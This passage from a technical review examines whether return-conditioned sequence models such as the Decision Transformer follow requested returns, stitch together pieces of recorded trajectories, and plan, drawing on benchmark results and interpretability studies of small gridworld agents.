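Without randomness, ε is 0 and the model achieves the return the user asked for, so the policy is optimal if the user asked for the best attainable return.

A little randomness can do a lot of damage. For an episode of 1,000 steps, even with full coverage, the bound is below the largest possible return only if ε is below 1 in 3,000. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0.99, and another gives 1 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise. Asking for a return of 1 selects the second action, which gives 0.01 on average. Making the win rarer doesn't reduce the harm, because it lowers both ε and α (fewer recordings reach 1), so the ratio ε/α stays about the same.

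Coverage is also a demanding condition, because the best attainable return has coverage only if some recorded episode from the same start already achieved it. In the plus-shaped grid, no recorded episode from the west end earned a return of 6, so the theorem gives no guarantee there, even though the grid is deterministic.

Return conditioning can require an impossible amount of data when good behaviour is present in the data but rare. In another deterministic example, the agent's first action leads to one of two places where it can collect points. After the better first action, each point takes one move, which the data policy makes a tenth of the time. After the worse one, each point takes two moves, and the data policy makes each of them half the time. A point is therefore more common after the worse action (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, against 0.1), so asking for any moderate return favours that action.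 Only returns above half the episode length (H/2) favour the better one. In a 20-step episode, at most one recording in ten billion reaches such a return. TD learning avoids the problem because it needs only examples of the individual moves.

The Decision Transformer meets the consistency condition automatically because its program subtracts each reward from the target. If the target stayed at 10 after the agent had already received 7, it would correspond to a total return of 17.

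### Conditioning on success instead of an exact return

The harm in the gambling tasks comes from conditioning on an exact return. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) studies the simpler case in which each episode either succeeds or fails, and proves that imitating the successful episodes exactly never lowers the success rate, even in a random environment. The result carries over to other returns if each episode counts as a success with a probability proportional to its return. In the example with the safe 3, that would mark 30% of the safe episodes and 10% of the gambles as successes. The conditioned policy would then play safe 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 75% of the time and average 2.5, compared with 2 for the data policy and 3 for a planner.

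The improvement can be tiny. In Russo's example, the data policy takes two actions equally often, and they succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505. Conditioning on success raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005, only 1% of the possible gain.

Raising the return needed to count as a success speeds up policy improvement at first. In Russo's example, one of a hundred actions reliably returns about 0.9, while the others vary between high and low returns and average 0.5. A moderately high threshold favors the reliable action, but a very high one favors the volatile actions and makes the policy worse than the one that generated the data. Filtered cloning has the same trade-off.

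### Whether real models deliver the return requested

All of this assumes perfect training. A real network may also fail to learn the ideal policy, which requires a different fix. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues, 2025) extends Brandfonbrener and colleagues' theorem to continuous rewards and splits the gap between the requested and actual return into two parts. One part shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of recorded trajectories. The other is a bias without this dependence on n. The paper also measures the gap in a version of the Decision Transformer that takes a target for safety costs as well as for reward. Depending on the task, the model exceeded the cost limit, stayed needlessly far below it, or did both at different settings.

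Chen and colleagues, who made the first measurements, reported that the original Decision Transformer's actual returns correlated highly with its target returns on every task they tried, and matched them almost perfectly on Pong, HalfCheetah and Walker.

Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024), in *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, found a model that did much worse. They trained a Decision Transformer on medium-replay data from Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, and tracked the return-to-go, which should reach zero at the end of each episode. For every target, it fell in a nearly straight line to far below zero, so the robot kept earning reward at about the same rate after reaching its target.

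"Return-Aligned Decision Transformer" traces the original model's failure to match its target returns to attention. In the first layer, the state token that produces the action gave most of its attention to other state tokens and very little to the returns. Attention weights alone are weak evidence, since a small weight can still carry an influential signal. The results of the redesigned model, RADT, are stronger evidence. RADT processes the returns separately and uses them to adjust every state and action token, so the network cannot easily bypass them. On the Ant data, this cut the average error from 23.2 to 3.5, on a scale where the lowest target is 0 and the highest is 100. Both models learned from the same recordings, and the targets lay within the range of returns in those recordings, so the original model's error was mostly a failure to learn and not a result of luck in the data.

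Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, tested a wider range of targets and found that HalfCheetah's behaviour barely changed with the requested return. This seems to contradict Chen and colleagues, but much of the difference comes from the choice of targets. Tanaka and colleagues used seven targets between the bottom 5% and the top 5% of the returns in each dataset, while Yang and Zhang went from the benchmark's minimum return to its maximum, whatever the dataset contained. Their errors for HalfCheetah were:

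| HalfCheetah recordings | Decision Transformer, recorded range | RADT, recorded range | Decision Transformer, full range | RADT, full range | Q-ALIGN DT, full range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-replay | 7.2 | 1.8 | 30.9 | 50.2 | 17.8 |
| Medium | 36.9 | 36.3 | 29.2 | 25.2 | 12.4 |
| Medium-expert | 17.0 | 10.6 | 19.8 | 17.6 | 1.2 |

The recorded-range columns give average absolute errors and the other columns give root-mean-square errors, each on its own 100-point scale, so the numbers are only roughly comparable. On either measure, a policy that ignored its target and always landed in the middle of the range would have an error of about 29.

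On medium-replay data, the Decision Transformer followed its target return well within the recorded range, as Chen and colleagues had found. Over the full range, it did no better than a policy that ignores the target. Many of the extra targets are far above any return in the recordings, so training does not determine how the model responds to them. RADT was accurate within the recorded range but did even worse over the full range, with an error of 50.2.

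On the medium data, the Decision Transformer's errors are as large in both studies as those of a policy that ignores the requested return. As with the expert pendulum recordings, the cause may be too little variation in returns, since a single policy produced all the data. A model that behaves much the same whatever return the user requests is not working out how to reach that return. It might still plan towards some fixed goal, but these measurements provide no evidence of this.

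Yang and Zhang's own model, Q-ALIGN DT, reduces the error with help from TD learning. During training, the method raises or lowers the target slightly and checks the new action with a learned Q-function. It penalizes the model when a higher target leads to an action with a lower estimated value, or the reverse. Across nine datasets for Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah, the average error fell from 21.4 for the Decision Transformer to 9.0. Higher targets also made the HalfCheetah robot run faster. When the team translated requested speeds into target returns, the model could run at those speeds without further training. Its average score on that task was −142, compared with −765 for the Decision Transformer (closer to zero is better).

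A model can score well without following its target return. Yang and Zhang also tested QT and QCS, two earlier methods that train a return-conditioned model to prefer actions with high Q-values. Both scored well above the Decision Transformer on the benchmarks but followed the target less closely, with average errors of 34.2 and 32.8. They tended to pursue a high return whatever target the user set. Benchmark scores do not reveal this because they usually come from a single high target.

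### Targets above anything in the data

Chen and colleagues found one case of extrapolation, in the Atari game Seaquest, where asking for more than the best recorded return produced returns above it. But later tests suggest such requests are risky. The Multi-Game Decision Transformer chooses its own targets by sampling from the returns it predicts for expert play. According to *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer* (2025), it may choose targets that no recorded episode achieved. A method that draws feasible targets from the recorded returns raised the average over the middle half of the scores from 1.35 to 1.73.

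*Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (Pei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removed the best trajectories from the Hopper and Walker medium-replay data, so that high targets required extrapolation. The Decision Transformer's actual returns often strayed from the targets where few trajectories remained. The paper's alternative, Doctor, generates many candidate actions from targets close to the requested one, estimates each action's value with a TD-trained part of the network, and executes the action whose estimate is closest to the requested return. If the request is higher than every estimate, Doctor therefore takes the action with the highest estimate.

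On Walker's medium data, this selection step reduced the error from 28.6 to 12.0, although results varied considerably between training runs. The gain came from comparing alternatives by their predicted consequences before acting, which is part of planning. However, a program outside the network does the comparing, and it uses learned values of single actions without working out the steps that would follow.

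## Tests of whether return-conditioned models can stitch

A user who asks for a higher return than any recording achieved relies on the model to extrapolate. Sometimes the recordings contain everything needed to earn that return, but in separate pieces. In the plus-shaped grid, the south run and the east run each contain half of the best route. A planner that had learned what each move does could join the halves, but a model that only replays whole recordings could not, so failing this test counts against planning. Passing it does not establish planning, because a TD learner could also join them.

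### Shortest paths from random walks

Chen and colleagues introduced the Decision Transformer with a demonstration in which it appears to stitch. They built a fixed graph of 20 nodes with one-way links and recorded 1,000 random walks of ten steps each. Each step earned a reward of −1 until the walk reached a goal node, so the return-to-go at a node was minus the number of steps remaining. They then used the model to generate shortest paths, although the recorded walks had been random.

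In this demonstration the model predicted returns-to-go as well as actions, and it set its own target at every node. To choose a target, it combined its prediction of the steps left, k, with a fixed preference for short paths:

P(k) ∝ P_model(k) × (11 − k)¹⁰

A one-step finish gets about 165 times the weight of a five-step finish that the model considers equally likely.

The generated paths were nearly as short as possible. Most reproduced part of a recorded walk, but 15.8% matched no recorded walk. Chen and colleagues describe these as stitched together from suboptimal segments. They present the result as policy improvement without dynamic programming, the family of methods that includes TD learning.

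Novelty alone is weak evidence of stitching, since a plain clone of the random walks would also produce routes that aren't in the data. The result is interesting because the paths were also short, although the reported lengths cover all the generated paths together, not the new ones separately.

Random walks also make joining unusually easy. A random walker's next step does not depend on where it came from, so the data gives the model no pattern linking its next move to its earlier ones. Any route through the graph could have appeared in the data, and some are missing only because there were just 1,000 walks. In the grid, by contrast, every robot coming from the west turns south.

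The choice of targets also helped. At each node, the model picked a new, short target using its own prediction of how soon a walk might reach the goal, which is close to a learned value estimate. The benchmark versions of the Decision Transformer have no such step. The demonstration shows that a transformer can produce new short routes from data like these, but it does not test whether the standard model can stitch.

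### Two recordings without a right answer

A much smaller example shows where the standard model runs into trouble. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Free from Bellman Completeness*, describe a task with three states and two actions. The agent starts in s₁, moves to s₂ whatever it does, and then moves to s₃, where the episode ends. Action a₁ always pays 0 and action a₂ always pays 1, so the best policy takes a₂ twice and earns 2. The data hold two recordings:

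| Recording | Return-to-go at s₁ | Action at s₁ | Return-to-go at s₂ | Action at s₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | a₁ | 1 | a₂ |
| B | 1 | a₂ | 0 | a₁ |

Together, the two recordings cover both actions in both states where the agent has a choice. But neither earns a return of 2, so a model given a target of 2 at s₁ has no example to follow. The closest examples have a return-to-go of 1 and are split equally between a₁ and a₂. If the model imitates them, it takes the wrong action half the time.

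The difficulty remains even if the model takes the right first action, a₂. The remaining target is then 1, which is paired with a₂ at s₂ in recording A. But the only recording that starts with a₂ is B, and it continues with a₁. A model with memory therefore gets conflicting guidance, as it does at the crossing in the grid.

TD learning has no such trouble, because it works backwards from the reward for each move:

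- Q(s₂, a₁) = 0 and Q(s₂, a₂) = 1
- Q(s₁, a₁) = 0 + 1 = 1
- Q(s₁, a₂) = 1 + 1 = 2

It therefore takes a₂ in both states. Recording B's bad outcome does not lower the value of its first move, because the update uses the best action available at s₂ rather than the one recorded in B.

Zhou and colleagues prove that a Decision Transformer must sometimes fail here by assuming that a model faced with an unfamiliar history mixes what it learned for recorded histories that end in the same state. A real network need not do this. At s₂ the higher return-to-go is paired with a₂, and a network might apply that pattern at s₁ and choose correctly. The example is best read as showing that the data give the model no basis for the right choice, even though some trained networks may make it.

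The second result needs no such assumption, but it covers only models without memory. The example uses two worlds, each with a single state, two steps, and the actions left and right. In the first world, right gives a reward of 1 at step one and left gives 1 at step two, and the recordings are left-left and right-right. In the second world, left gives 1 at both steps, and the recordings are left-right and right-left. All other rewards are 0, so every recording has a return of 1. In both worlds, the data for step one pair a return-to-go of 1 once with left and once with right, and the data for step two pair 1 with left and 0 with right. The two training sets are therefore identical, but the best first move is right in the first world and left in the second, so any such model falls at least half a point short of the best return, on average, in one of them. A longer context would reveal the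 individual rewards, but the training loss on the first action would still be the same in both worlds.

### Simulating the missing recording

The repair that Zhou and colleagues propose, MBRCSL, fills the gap in the data without TD learning:

1. One network learns to predict the next state and reward from the current state and action. Another learns to imitate the recorded actions from the current state alone.
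2. The imitator acts inside the learned simulation, starting from recorded starting states.
3. The program keeps only the simulated episodes whose predicted return is higher than any in the recordings.
4. A return-conditioned policy learns from those episodes.

In the three-state task, the imitator takes each action half the time, so in a quarter of the simulated episodes it takes a₂ twice and earns 2. Only these episodes exceed the recorded maximum of 1, so the final policy learns to take a₂ in both states.

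The team then built a maze in which half the recordings reach the goal by a detour and the other half start along the direct route but stop partway. The best recorded return was 71.8. MBRCSL averaged 91.5, the Decision Transformer 57.2 and cloning the top 10% of recordings 54.0. The TD method CQL can stitch in principle, but it scored only 34.8 and its results varied widely between training runs.

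Three simulated robot-arm tasks gave a less expected result. In each, one set of recordings shows only the first phase of a job, such as opening a drawer, and another shows only the second phase, starting from a point where the first is already complete. The success rates were:

| Task | MBRCSL | CQL | Decision Transformer | Cloning from the current state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 48% | 22% | 0% | 7% |
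| Closed drawer | 51% | 11% | 0% | 38% |
| Blocked drawer | 68% | 34% | 0% | 61% |

The clone has no target return and no value estimates, yet it completed both phases in most attempts at the blocked drawer. In the recordings for that task, the first phase succeeds about 90% of the time and the second about 60%, so an agent that did one after the other would succeed in about 54% of attempts. The clone seems to have done this by imitating the first set of recordings until it reached a state where the second set begins. It saw only the current state, so its earlier steps could not keep it imitating the first set. This is stitching without planning, and it suggests that the Decision Transformer's memory was part of its problem, although the two models also differed in other ways.

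### Starts and goals that never occur together

The clone's success fits Ghugare and colleagues' account of stitching. A clone of the pooled data in effect samples one of the recorded agents' policies at every step, so it can start like one agent and finish like another. But a goal-conditioned model trains only on start-goal pairs that a single agent connected.

They also found that the usual maze benchmarks hardly test stitching. Most start-goal pairs in the D4RL maze tests already occur together in the training data. The recorded agent's direction in those mazes also depends largely on its position, so a model can do well while ignoring the goal.

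Their own datasets use the same mazes, with either a rolling ball or a four-legged robot. Each data-gathering policy stays within its own region, the regions overlap only slightly, and starts and goals within a region are random. At test time, the agent must travel from one region to another. In these mazes, the Decision Transformer receives a goal instead of a target return. A separate task does use a target return. The agent sees a room from its own viewpoint and earns a point for each of two keys. In every recording it collects one key, and at test time the model is given a target return of 2.

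Both the Decision Transformer and the small RvS network struggled with the unseen pairs. Increasing the data tenfold, to 10 million steps, barely helped the Decision Transformer in the ball mazes, and adding layers had no effect. The recordings contain every move the cross-region journeys require, so a model that had learned where moves lead and could search for a route would have had the information it needed. These failures are harder to reconcile with a general ability to plan than the tied benchmark scores were, but they do not rule out planning between familiar places.

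Success rates were low but not always zero, and small diagnostic tasks suggest why. In a five-state task, three of ten Decision Transformers trained with different random seeds completed a route that appeared in no training trajectory. All three had learned to go up from the starting state whatever the goal was. The other seven had learned to go right whenever they were given the test goal, whatever the state. When the data were changed so that the correct action from the starting state depended on the goal, all ten failed. In a larger version of the task, the same change reduced the number of successes from ten to zero. A model that ignores its goal is not planning a route to it, so a few successes on a stitching test are weak evidence of planning unless a check like this one shows that the model uses the goal.

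The paper's remedy changes only the training data. In one training example from the grid, the robot is at the west end, moves east, and has the crossing as its goal. The east run also passes through the crossing, so the method replaces the goal with a later state in that run, such as the east end. The model now has an example of setting out from the west to reach the east. In larger tasks, the method groups similar states into clusters, picks another state from the goal's cluster, and takes the new goal from later in that state's trajectory.

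With this change, RvS and the Decision Transformer each improved on five of the six maze tasks with ordinary state inputs. Of the four tasks with image inputs, including the one with the keys, RvS improved on all of them and the Decision Transformer on three. The method needs a sensible measure of which states are close. For example, two points on opposite sides of a thin wall are close in distance, but a route to one doesn't help in reaching what lies beyond the other.

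### Stitching with critics that copy observed returns

Bortkiewicz and colleagues tested whether stitching requires either TD learning or specially prepared data, as the evidence above might suggest. They compared TD methods with Monte Carlo methods, which learn from observed outcomes, using agents that pick up boxes and carry them to targets on an open grid.

Their test of exact stitching divides a 6-by-6 board into quarters. In training, the agent carries boxes from one quarter to an adjacent one. At test time it has to carry them to the diagonally opposite quarter, which it could do by combining two moves of the kind it had practiced, with the quarter in between as a shared waypoint. With one box, the TD version of DQN, a standard deep Q-learning method, was almost perfect, while the Monte Carlo methods did far worse at test time than in training. DQN's advantage shrank as boxes were added,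 and with four boxes DQN never succeeded. The agent commonly failed by carrying a box straight towards the diagonal quarter while others were still waiting, which created an arrangement it had never seen.

In the test of generalised stitching, the recorded pieces share no waypoint. On a 5-by-5 board with three boxes, one box starts on its target in every training episode, so the agent has to move only two, but at test time it has to move all three. Most of the Monte Carlo methods did nearly as well in this test as in training. The exception was the Monte Carlo version of DQN, whose poor scores the team attributes mainly to weak exploration.

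This second test requires a weaker form of stitching. Once the agent has placed one box, it is in a situation like those it trained on, and a habit of carrying any misplaced box to an empty target would be enough to finish the task. The result therefore shows that a network can extend what it has learned to a longer task without TD learning, but it does not contradict the Monte Carlo methods' large losses in the quarters test.

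Increasing the size of the critic (a network that estimates how good each action is) had the largest effect. Going from two layers of 256 units to eight layers of 1,024 units reduced the drop in performance from training to test for both TD and Monte Carlo methods.

That seems to contradict Ghugare and colleagues, who found no benefit from a deeper Decision Transformer, but the two experiments differ in several ways that could matter. Unlike a Decision Transformer, the box-moving agents gathered 500 million steps of their own experience, so they could try actions and learn from the results. They also chose actions by comparing the critic's scores for the alternatives, which a Decision Transformer doesn't do. The test of model size used the three-box task, not the quarters. A much larger Decision Transformer might still stitch, but these results are not evidence that it would.

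### Putting value estimates into the sequence model

Several methods try to give the Decision Transformer what a critic has. The earliest, by Yamagata, Khalil and Santos-Rodríguez (2022), in *Q-learning Decision Transformer*, corrects the returns-to-go in the recordings. It first trains CQL on the data to get an estimate V(s) of the best return available from each state. It then works backwards through each recording and replaces the label at step t by

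Rₜ = rₜ + max(Rₜ₊₁, V(sₜ₊₁))

and trains an ordinary Decision Transformer on the new labels.

In the grid's south run, the return-to-go at the crossing is −2, but the east run shows that the crossing is worth 8. The cell before the crossing therefore gets −1 + 8 = 7, and the west end gets 6. The transformer now has an example of walking east from the west end with a target of 6. The turn to the south keeps its label of −2, so the bad half of the recording still looks bad.

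The results follow CQL's closely. In mazes that pay only at the goal, the scores were:

| Maze | CQL | Decision Transformer | With corrected returns | With corrected, discounted returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-shaped | 94.7 | 31.0 | 57.3 | 82.9 |
| Medium | 41.8 | 8.2 | 13.3 | 48.5 |
| Large | 49.6 | 2.3 | 31.0 | 62.0 |

The last column uses returns discounted the same way as CQL's values, so that the two are comparable. The large maze needed a different discount, and the team tuned such settings with access to the environment, which a strictly offline method would not have.

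A further test removed the best recordings from Hopper's medium-replay data. CQL generally scored higher than the best remaining recording, but the plain Decision Transformer never did. The corrected version scored close to CQL once 40% or more of the recordings were removed. However, the correction can lower scores when CQL's value estimates are wrong. On the Walker medium-replay data with all the reward moved to the end, CQL overestimated the value of most states, and the corrected version scored 29.6, compared with 51.6 for the plain Decision Transformer.

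Even with corrected labels, the robot's target at the crossing favours east while its memory favours south. In *Elastic Decision Transformer*, Wu, Wang and Hamaya (2023) address this conflict by varying how much history the model uses. They train it to estimate the highest return that recordings achieved after a given stretch of history, using a loss that penalises underestimates 99 times as heavily as overestimates. Before each action, the program tries histories of different lengths, keeps the one with the highest estimate, and has the model predict the action from that history alone. At the crossing, the full history from the west gives an estimate of −2 and the crossing by itself gives 8, so the program drops the earlier history and the robot turns east.

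This model would still fail in the grid because it would never reach the crossing. It estimates returns from the recordings, and those that start at the west end earned −4 and 2. Its target return would therefore be 2, and it would take the side door. A shorter memory fixes the decision at the crossing, but the earlier decision at the west end can be fixed with corrected labels.

On six D4RL datasets for Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah, the elastic version averaged 63.4, against 52.5 for the Decision Transformer and 66.7 for IQL, a TD method. Over eight datasets including Ant, the scores totaled 570 with an adjustable history length, 508 with a fixed length of 20 and 484 with a fixed length of 5, so always using a short history did not help.

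The gains that Wu and colleagues attribute to stitching may come mostly from avoiding the influence of poor recordings. The model improved most on the medium-replay data, but it chose short histories more often on the medium data, where it gained little. Its scores on the medium-replay datasets for Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah average 67.2. Filtered cloning, which does nothing to join recordings, averaged 69.4 on the same tasks in Omori and colleagues' tests.

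Newer methods drop the return-to-go. *Target-Aligned Fusion for Decision-Sequence Learning under Dynamics Shift* (2025) combines recordings from environments with slightly different dynamics, where returns are not comparable. Separate critics estimate each action's advantage over the usual value of the state, and the transformer receives that estimate instead of a return-to-go.

Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *QHyer*, work on tasks that pay only when the agent reaches a goal. There the return-to-go records whether a whole attempt succeeded, and says nothing about which parts of a failed attempt were useful. They replace it with the estimated probability of reaching the goal after each action. At test time, the model predicts a value near the top of the range for its current state and then the action that goes with it. They also combine attention with Mamba, a recurrent layer that learns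 how much of the past to keep. Their comparison on the four-legged robot's mazes takes the other methods' scores from the original papers:

| AntMaze data | Decision Transformer | Elastic version | Decision Mamba | RvS | IQL | QHyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, play | 0.8 | 0.0 | 79.6 | 58.1 | 71.2 | 92.2 |
| Medium, diverse | 0.5 | 0.0 | 83.2 | 67.3 | 70.0 | 94.0 |
| Large, play | 0.0 | 0.0 | 23.2 | 32.4 | 39.6 | 44.2 |
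| Large, diverse | 0.0 | 0.0 | 34.6 | 32.9 | 47.5 | 57.5 |

Lei and colleagues interpret the zeros as confirmation that returns-to-go prevent stitching, but the other results in the table make that hard to accept as the whole explanation. Decision Mamba keeps the return-to-go and replaces only the attention layers, yet it scores about 80 on the medium mazes. RvS has neither memory nor value estimates. Ghugare and colleagues also report that most test pairs in these mazes occur in the training data.

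Value estimates seem to contribute. Removing them from QHyer gave the worst results of any version tested, and more accurate estimators gave better results. With the value estimates held fixed, the choice of layers mattered less on a robot-arm task with a cube, where attention alone succeeded in 74% of attempts, Mamba alone in 80% and the combination in 84%.

### Which part does the stitching

The repairs place the joining step in different parts of the system:

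| Method | What it adds | Source of the added information | Where pieces of recordings meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBRCSL | Simulated episodes | A learned simulation | In the new training data |
| Goal swapping | New goals for old actions | Overlaps between recordings | In the new training data |
| Q-learning Decision Transformer | Corrected returns-to-go | TD learning | In the value function, before the transformer trains |
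| Elastic Decision Transformer | A choice of history length | Highest recorded returns | At test time, when the program cuts the history |
| QHyer | Chances of reaching the goal | Recorded outcomes | In the value estimator, if it generalises across recordings |

The Q-learning Decision Transformer is the clearest case. It differs from the ordinary Decision Transformer only in its training labels. It stitches when CQL's values are good and gets worse when they are bad, so the stitching comes from the value function. The same reasoning applies to the two methods that create new training data.

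The elastic version is harder to separate into parts, because one network predicts both the action and the best return. Before acting, it compares different lengths of history, but it does not work out what would happen after any of them, as a planner would. QHyer has a different problem, because its estimator learns from what followed each action within a single recording, as a Monte Carlo method does. In the grid, no robot that walked east from the west end ever reached the east end, so the estimator could give that move a good chance of getting there only by generalising from the east run.

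Once trained, a Q-learning Decision Transformer can follow a stitched route without CQL. But it relies on an earlier calculation by TD learning, so both it and the TD learner would fail if a new wall blocked the east arm.

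## What has been found inside Decision Transformers

Performance alone doesn't show whether a Decision Transformer plans, because a model that cannot combine two recorded trajectories might still plan in familiar situations, and one that scores well might only imitate. Examining the network's activations could settle the question, but few researchers have done so. The most detailed work covers two small models trained on grid worlds. For the larger robot-control models, most of the evidence concerns attention, which shows which past inputs a model uses but not how far ahead it computes.

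### A one-layer model among moving obstacles

*Decision Transformer Interpretability* (Bloom and Colognese, 2023) uses a task simple enough to trace almost by hand. An agent in a walled room has to reach a green goal square while obstacles move about at random. It can go forward, turn left or turn right. Reaching the goal earns a reward of up to 1, which is lower if the agent arrives slowly. Walking into a wall or an obstacle gives a reward of −1 and ends the episode. The training data was recorded from another agent while it was still learning the task, so it includes many failures.

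The team trained models with up to two layers and up to nine time steps of context. The most reliable had one layer, two attention heads and a context of a single step, so its only inputs are the target return and the 7-by-7 patch of squares in the agent's view. It behaves in three distinct ways:

| Requested return | Walls | Obstacles | Goal square |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | avoids | does not avoid | avoids |
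| 0 | avoids | avoids | avoids |
| 0.9 | avoids | avoids | enters |

With a target of 0, the agent usually survives until time runs out. With a target of −1, it could fail just as well by hitting a wall, but it appears not to.

Bloom and Colognese removed the normalisation layers and some of the nonlinear steps to find out which components produce these behaviours. The score for each action then splits into a sum of contributions, one from each part of the network. They mostly tracked the score for going forward minus the score for turning right. They also ablated components one at a time. Without the first head, an agent with a target of −1 walked into the goal when it approached from above, and without the MLP, it did so when it approached from the left. Without the second head, an agent with a target of 0.9 walked into obstacles.

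The network handles goal avoidance in different places depending on which side the agent approaches from, as we would expect if it had learned separate patterns. Entering the goal from either side makes a return of −1 impossible, so a network that predicted this consequence would have little reason to handle the two approaches separately.

Avoiding walls needs no attention at all. The environment describes each square with a number for the type of object and a number for its colour, and the model multiplies these by learned weights. For the square directly ahead, the contribution to going forward over turning right is roughly

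0.27 × object number − 0.742 × colour number

This gives −3.17 for a wall, 0.27 for an empty square, 0.14 for an obstacle and 1.42 for the goal. The raw input therefore pushes the agent strongly away from walls and mildly towards the goal, but obstacles have almost no effect. This is partly because obstacles are numbered 6 and the goal 8, so the network's input for an obstacle is three quarters of its input for the goal. Early versions that learned to avoid obstacles also avoided the goal, until the team trained them more often on the final steps of episodes.

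The second head deals with obstacles through a small circuit, meaning a set of components that together produce a behaviour. At the state token, where the model predicts the action, the head can draw on the return token or on the state token itself:

1. If the square ahead is empty, the head attends to the return token. A positive target return favours going forward.
2. If something is ahead, the query from the state token no longer matches the return token's key, and the head attends to the state token instead. The push forward from the return is lost.
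3. What the head copies from the state token lowers the score for going forward when the object number ahead is high, as it is for an obstacle.
4. The MLP amplifies the result, which helps it outweigh the general tendency to go forward.

The target is a single number that scales a fixed vector, so a negative target would tend to reverse the matching in the first two steps. That may be why the same head does not keep the agent away from obstacles when the target is −1.

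Bloom and Colognese summarise the model as a set of rules that choose an action from the target return and a feature of the agent's view. For example, the model turns when the target is 0.9 and an obstacle is ahead, or when the target is −1 and the goal is ahead. These rules cover everything in the table, and none of them requires the network to represent where the agent will be two moves later. Even reaching the goal may not require planning a route, because the room has a fixed size, the goal never moves, and the model tends to travel clockwise around the grid, a habit the analysis does not fully explain.

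Bloom and Colognese call their results "proof of concept (and practice!)" rather than rigorous evidence. The network also uses information from many squares besides the one ahead, so the rules are a simplification.

The study was unlikely to find planning in such a small model on this task. The obstacles move at random, so planning several moves ahead has limited value, and the layout never changes, so there are no new routes to work out. The study does show that a model can respond sensibly to a requested return without forecasting how it will achieve that return.

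### A model that has to remember

*A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator* (Bloom, 2023) describes Bloom's next model, MemoryDT, which was trained on a memory task. The model has three layers with eight heads each and takes the last nine time steps as input. In the task, the agent starts next to a ball or a key and walks down a corridor to a junction with a ball on one side and a key on the other. It earns a reward for going to the object that matches the first one. Only the first object and the arrangement of the other two vary, so the task has four versions.

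The 24,000 recorded episodes came from an agent that had mastered the task. It acted roughly as trained in a third of them, and Bloom made its choices much more random in the rest.

MemoryDT walks to the junction and turns towards the matching object when its target is 0.9, and turns the other way when its target is 0. Bloom then took over the controls and found that after a turn in the wrong direction, the model usually still predicted going forward, regardless of which move it had favoured just before. A planner with a target of 0.9 would turn back. Bloom suggests that an unusual move can make the model continue as if it were the more random agent, which is consistent with the model imitating whichever kind of recording the history resembles.

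One behaviour does look deliberate, like checking a fact before acting on it. In one of the four versions, with a high target, the model does not strongly favour any action at the junction. If the agent always takes the most probable action, it turns right twice, which brings the first object back into view, then turns right again and collects the reward. But with a target of 0 in the same situation, the model turns towards the wrong object 88% of the time, so it already has information about which choice loses. Bloom did not explain this contradiction. A habit copied from the recorded agent would produce the same behaviour.

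Activation patching showed that information about the first object travels directly from the time step at which it was visible to the token where the model predicts the turn. For the target return, patching the output of one MLP restored 87% of the effect, but patching the output of the next restored none, which Bloom found odd enough to suspect a mistake.

Bloom and Bailey (2023), in *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT*, found a direction in the model's input vectors that represents the first object. MemoryDT has a learned vector for each object in each position, and adds up the vectors for everything in view. They took the six vectors most relevant to seeing the first object and found the direction along which those vectors varied most. This direction separated keys from balls regardless of position.

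They tested this direction in two ways. First, they predicted that adding two balls in particular positions to a view with a key would make the model act as if it had seen a ball. Most of these additions produced 80–90% of the effect of actually swapping the object. The additions also worked on a second model trained on the same data. Second, they directly changed the activations along the direction, which had much the same effect on the choice of turn.

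This is a proper causal test of a representation inside a Decision Transformer, but the representation is of something the agent saw in the past. It also lies in the input vectors, before any attention or MLP layer, so changing it is close to changing what the agent sees. The test shows how the model encodes an observation, but not what the later layers compute from it.

The correct turn depends on both the first object and the arrangement at the junction, so those layers must combine the two. Bloom and Bailey did not trace the circuit that does this or explain how the target return alters it. They also could not explain why, in one arrangement with a high target, reversing the first object often failed to reverse the turn.

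### What larger models take from their history

Studies of the standard robot-control models have concentrated on attention. Before replacing attention with a filter over neighbouring steps, Kim and colleagues examined a Decision Transformer trained on Hopper's medium data and found that its attention was spread over all 20 steps of context. They then learned the attention weights directly, as one fixed pattern, instead of computing them from queries and keys. This pattern concentrated on neighbouring steps, and the model scored far higher. The original model's broad attention was therefore probably a by-product of how it computes the weights rather than a sign that distant steps mattered.

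Wang and colleagues saw a similar change when they took the returns out of the transformer's input. On Hopper and HalfCheetah, the original model's attention was scattered, while the redesigned model's lay mostly on recent steps. On 2048, the original and the redesign both scored 0.93. (Paster and colleagues had reported only 0.57 for the original, so its score there seems to depend heavily on the implementation.)

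A more direct test changes the attention layers after training. Lawson and Qureshi (2023), in *Merging Decision Transformers*, took models trained on expert recordings of different robots and exchanged their attention weights. HalfCheetah and Walker could swap with no loss of return, although swaps involving Hopper did some damage. To see why this worked, the team removed attention altogether from models trained on several datasets:

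| Recordings | Robot | Original score | Without attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | HalfCheetah | 40.4 | 40.8 |
| Medium | Hopper | 76.4 | 52.2 |
| Medium | Walker | 75.3 | 74.3 |
| Expert | HalfCheetah | 89.9 | 90.1 |
| Expert | Hopper | 108.8 | 68.8 |
| Expert | Walker | 109.4 | 109.8 |
| Medium-expert | HalfCheetah | 88.6 | 41.5 |
| Medium-expert | Hopper | 108.3 | 74.1 |
| Medium-expert | Walker | 109.4 | 86.9 |

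Removing attention forces the model to act on the current state alone, without the history or the target return. The four HalfCheetah and Walker models trained on medium and expert data lost at most one point, so their scores did not depend on attention. This fits with the weak response to target returns in models trained on data from a single policy.

On the mixed recordings, removing all attention cut the HalfCheetah score from 88.6 to 41.5, almost exactly the score of the model trained only on medium data. Hopper also fell to about its medium level. The attention layers probably carried the information that determines which of the two recorded policies the model continues. That information could be the target return or the recent moves, and removing all attention at once does not separate the two.

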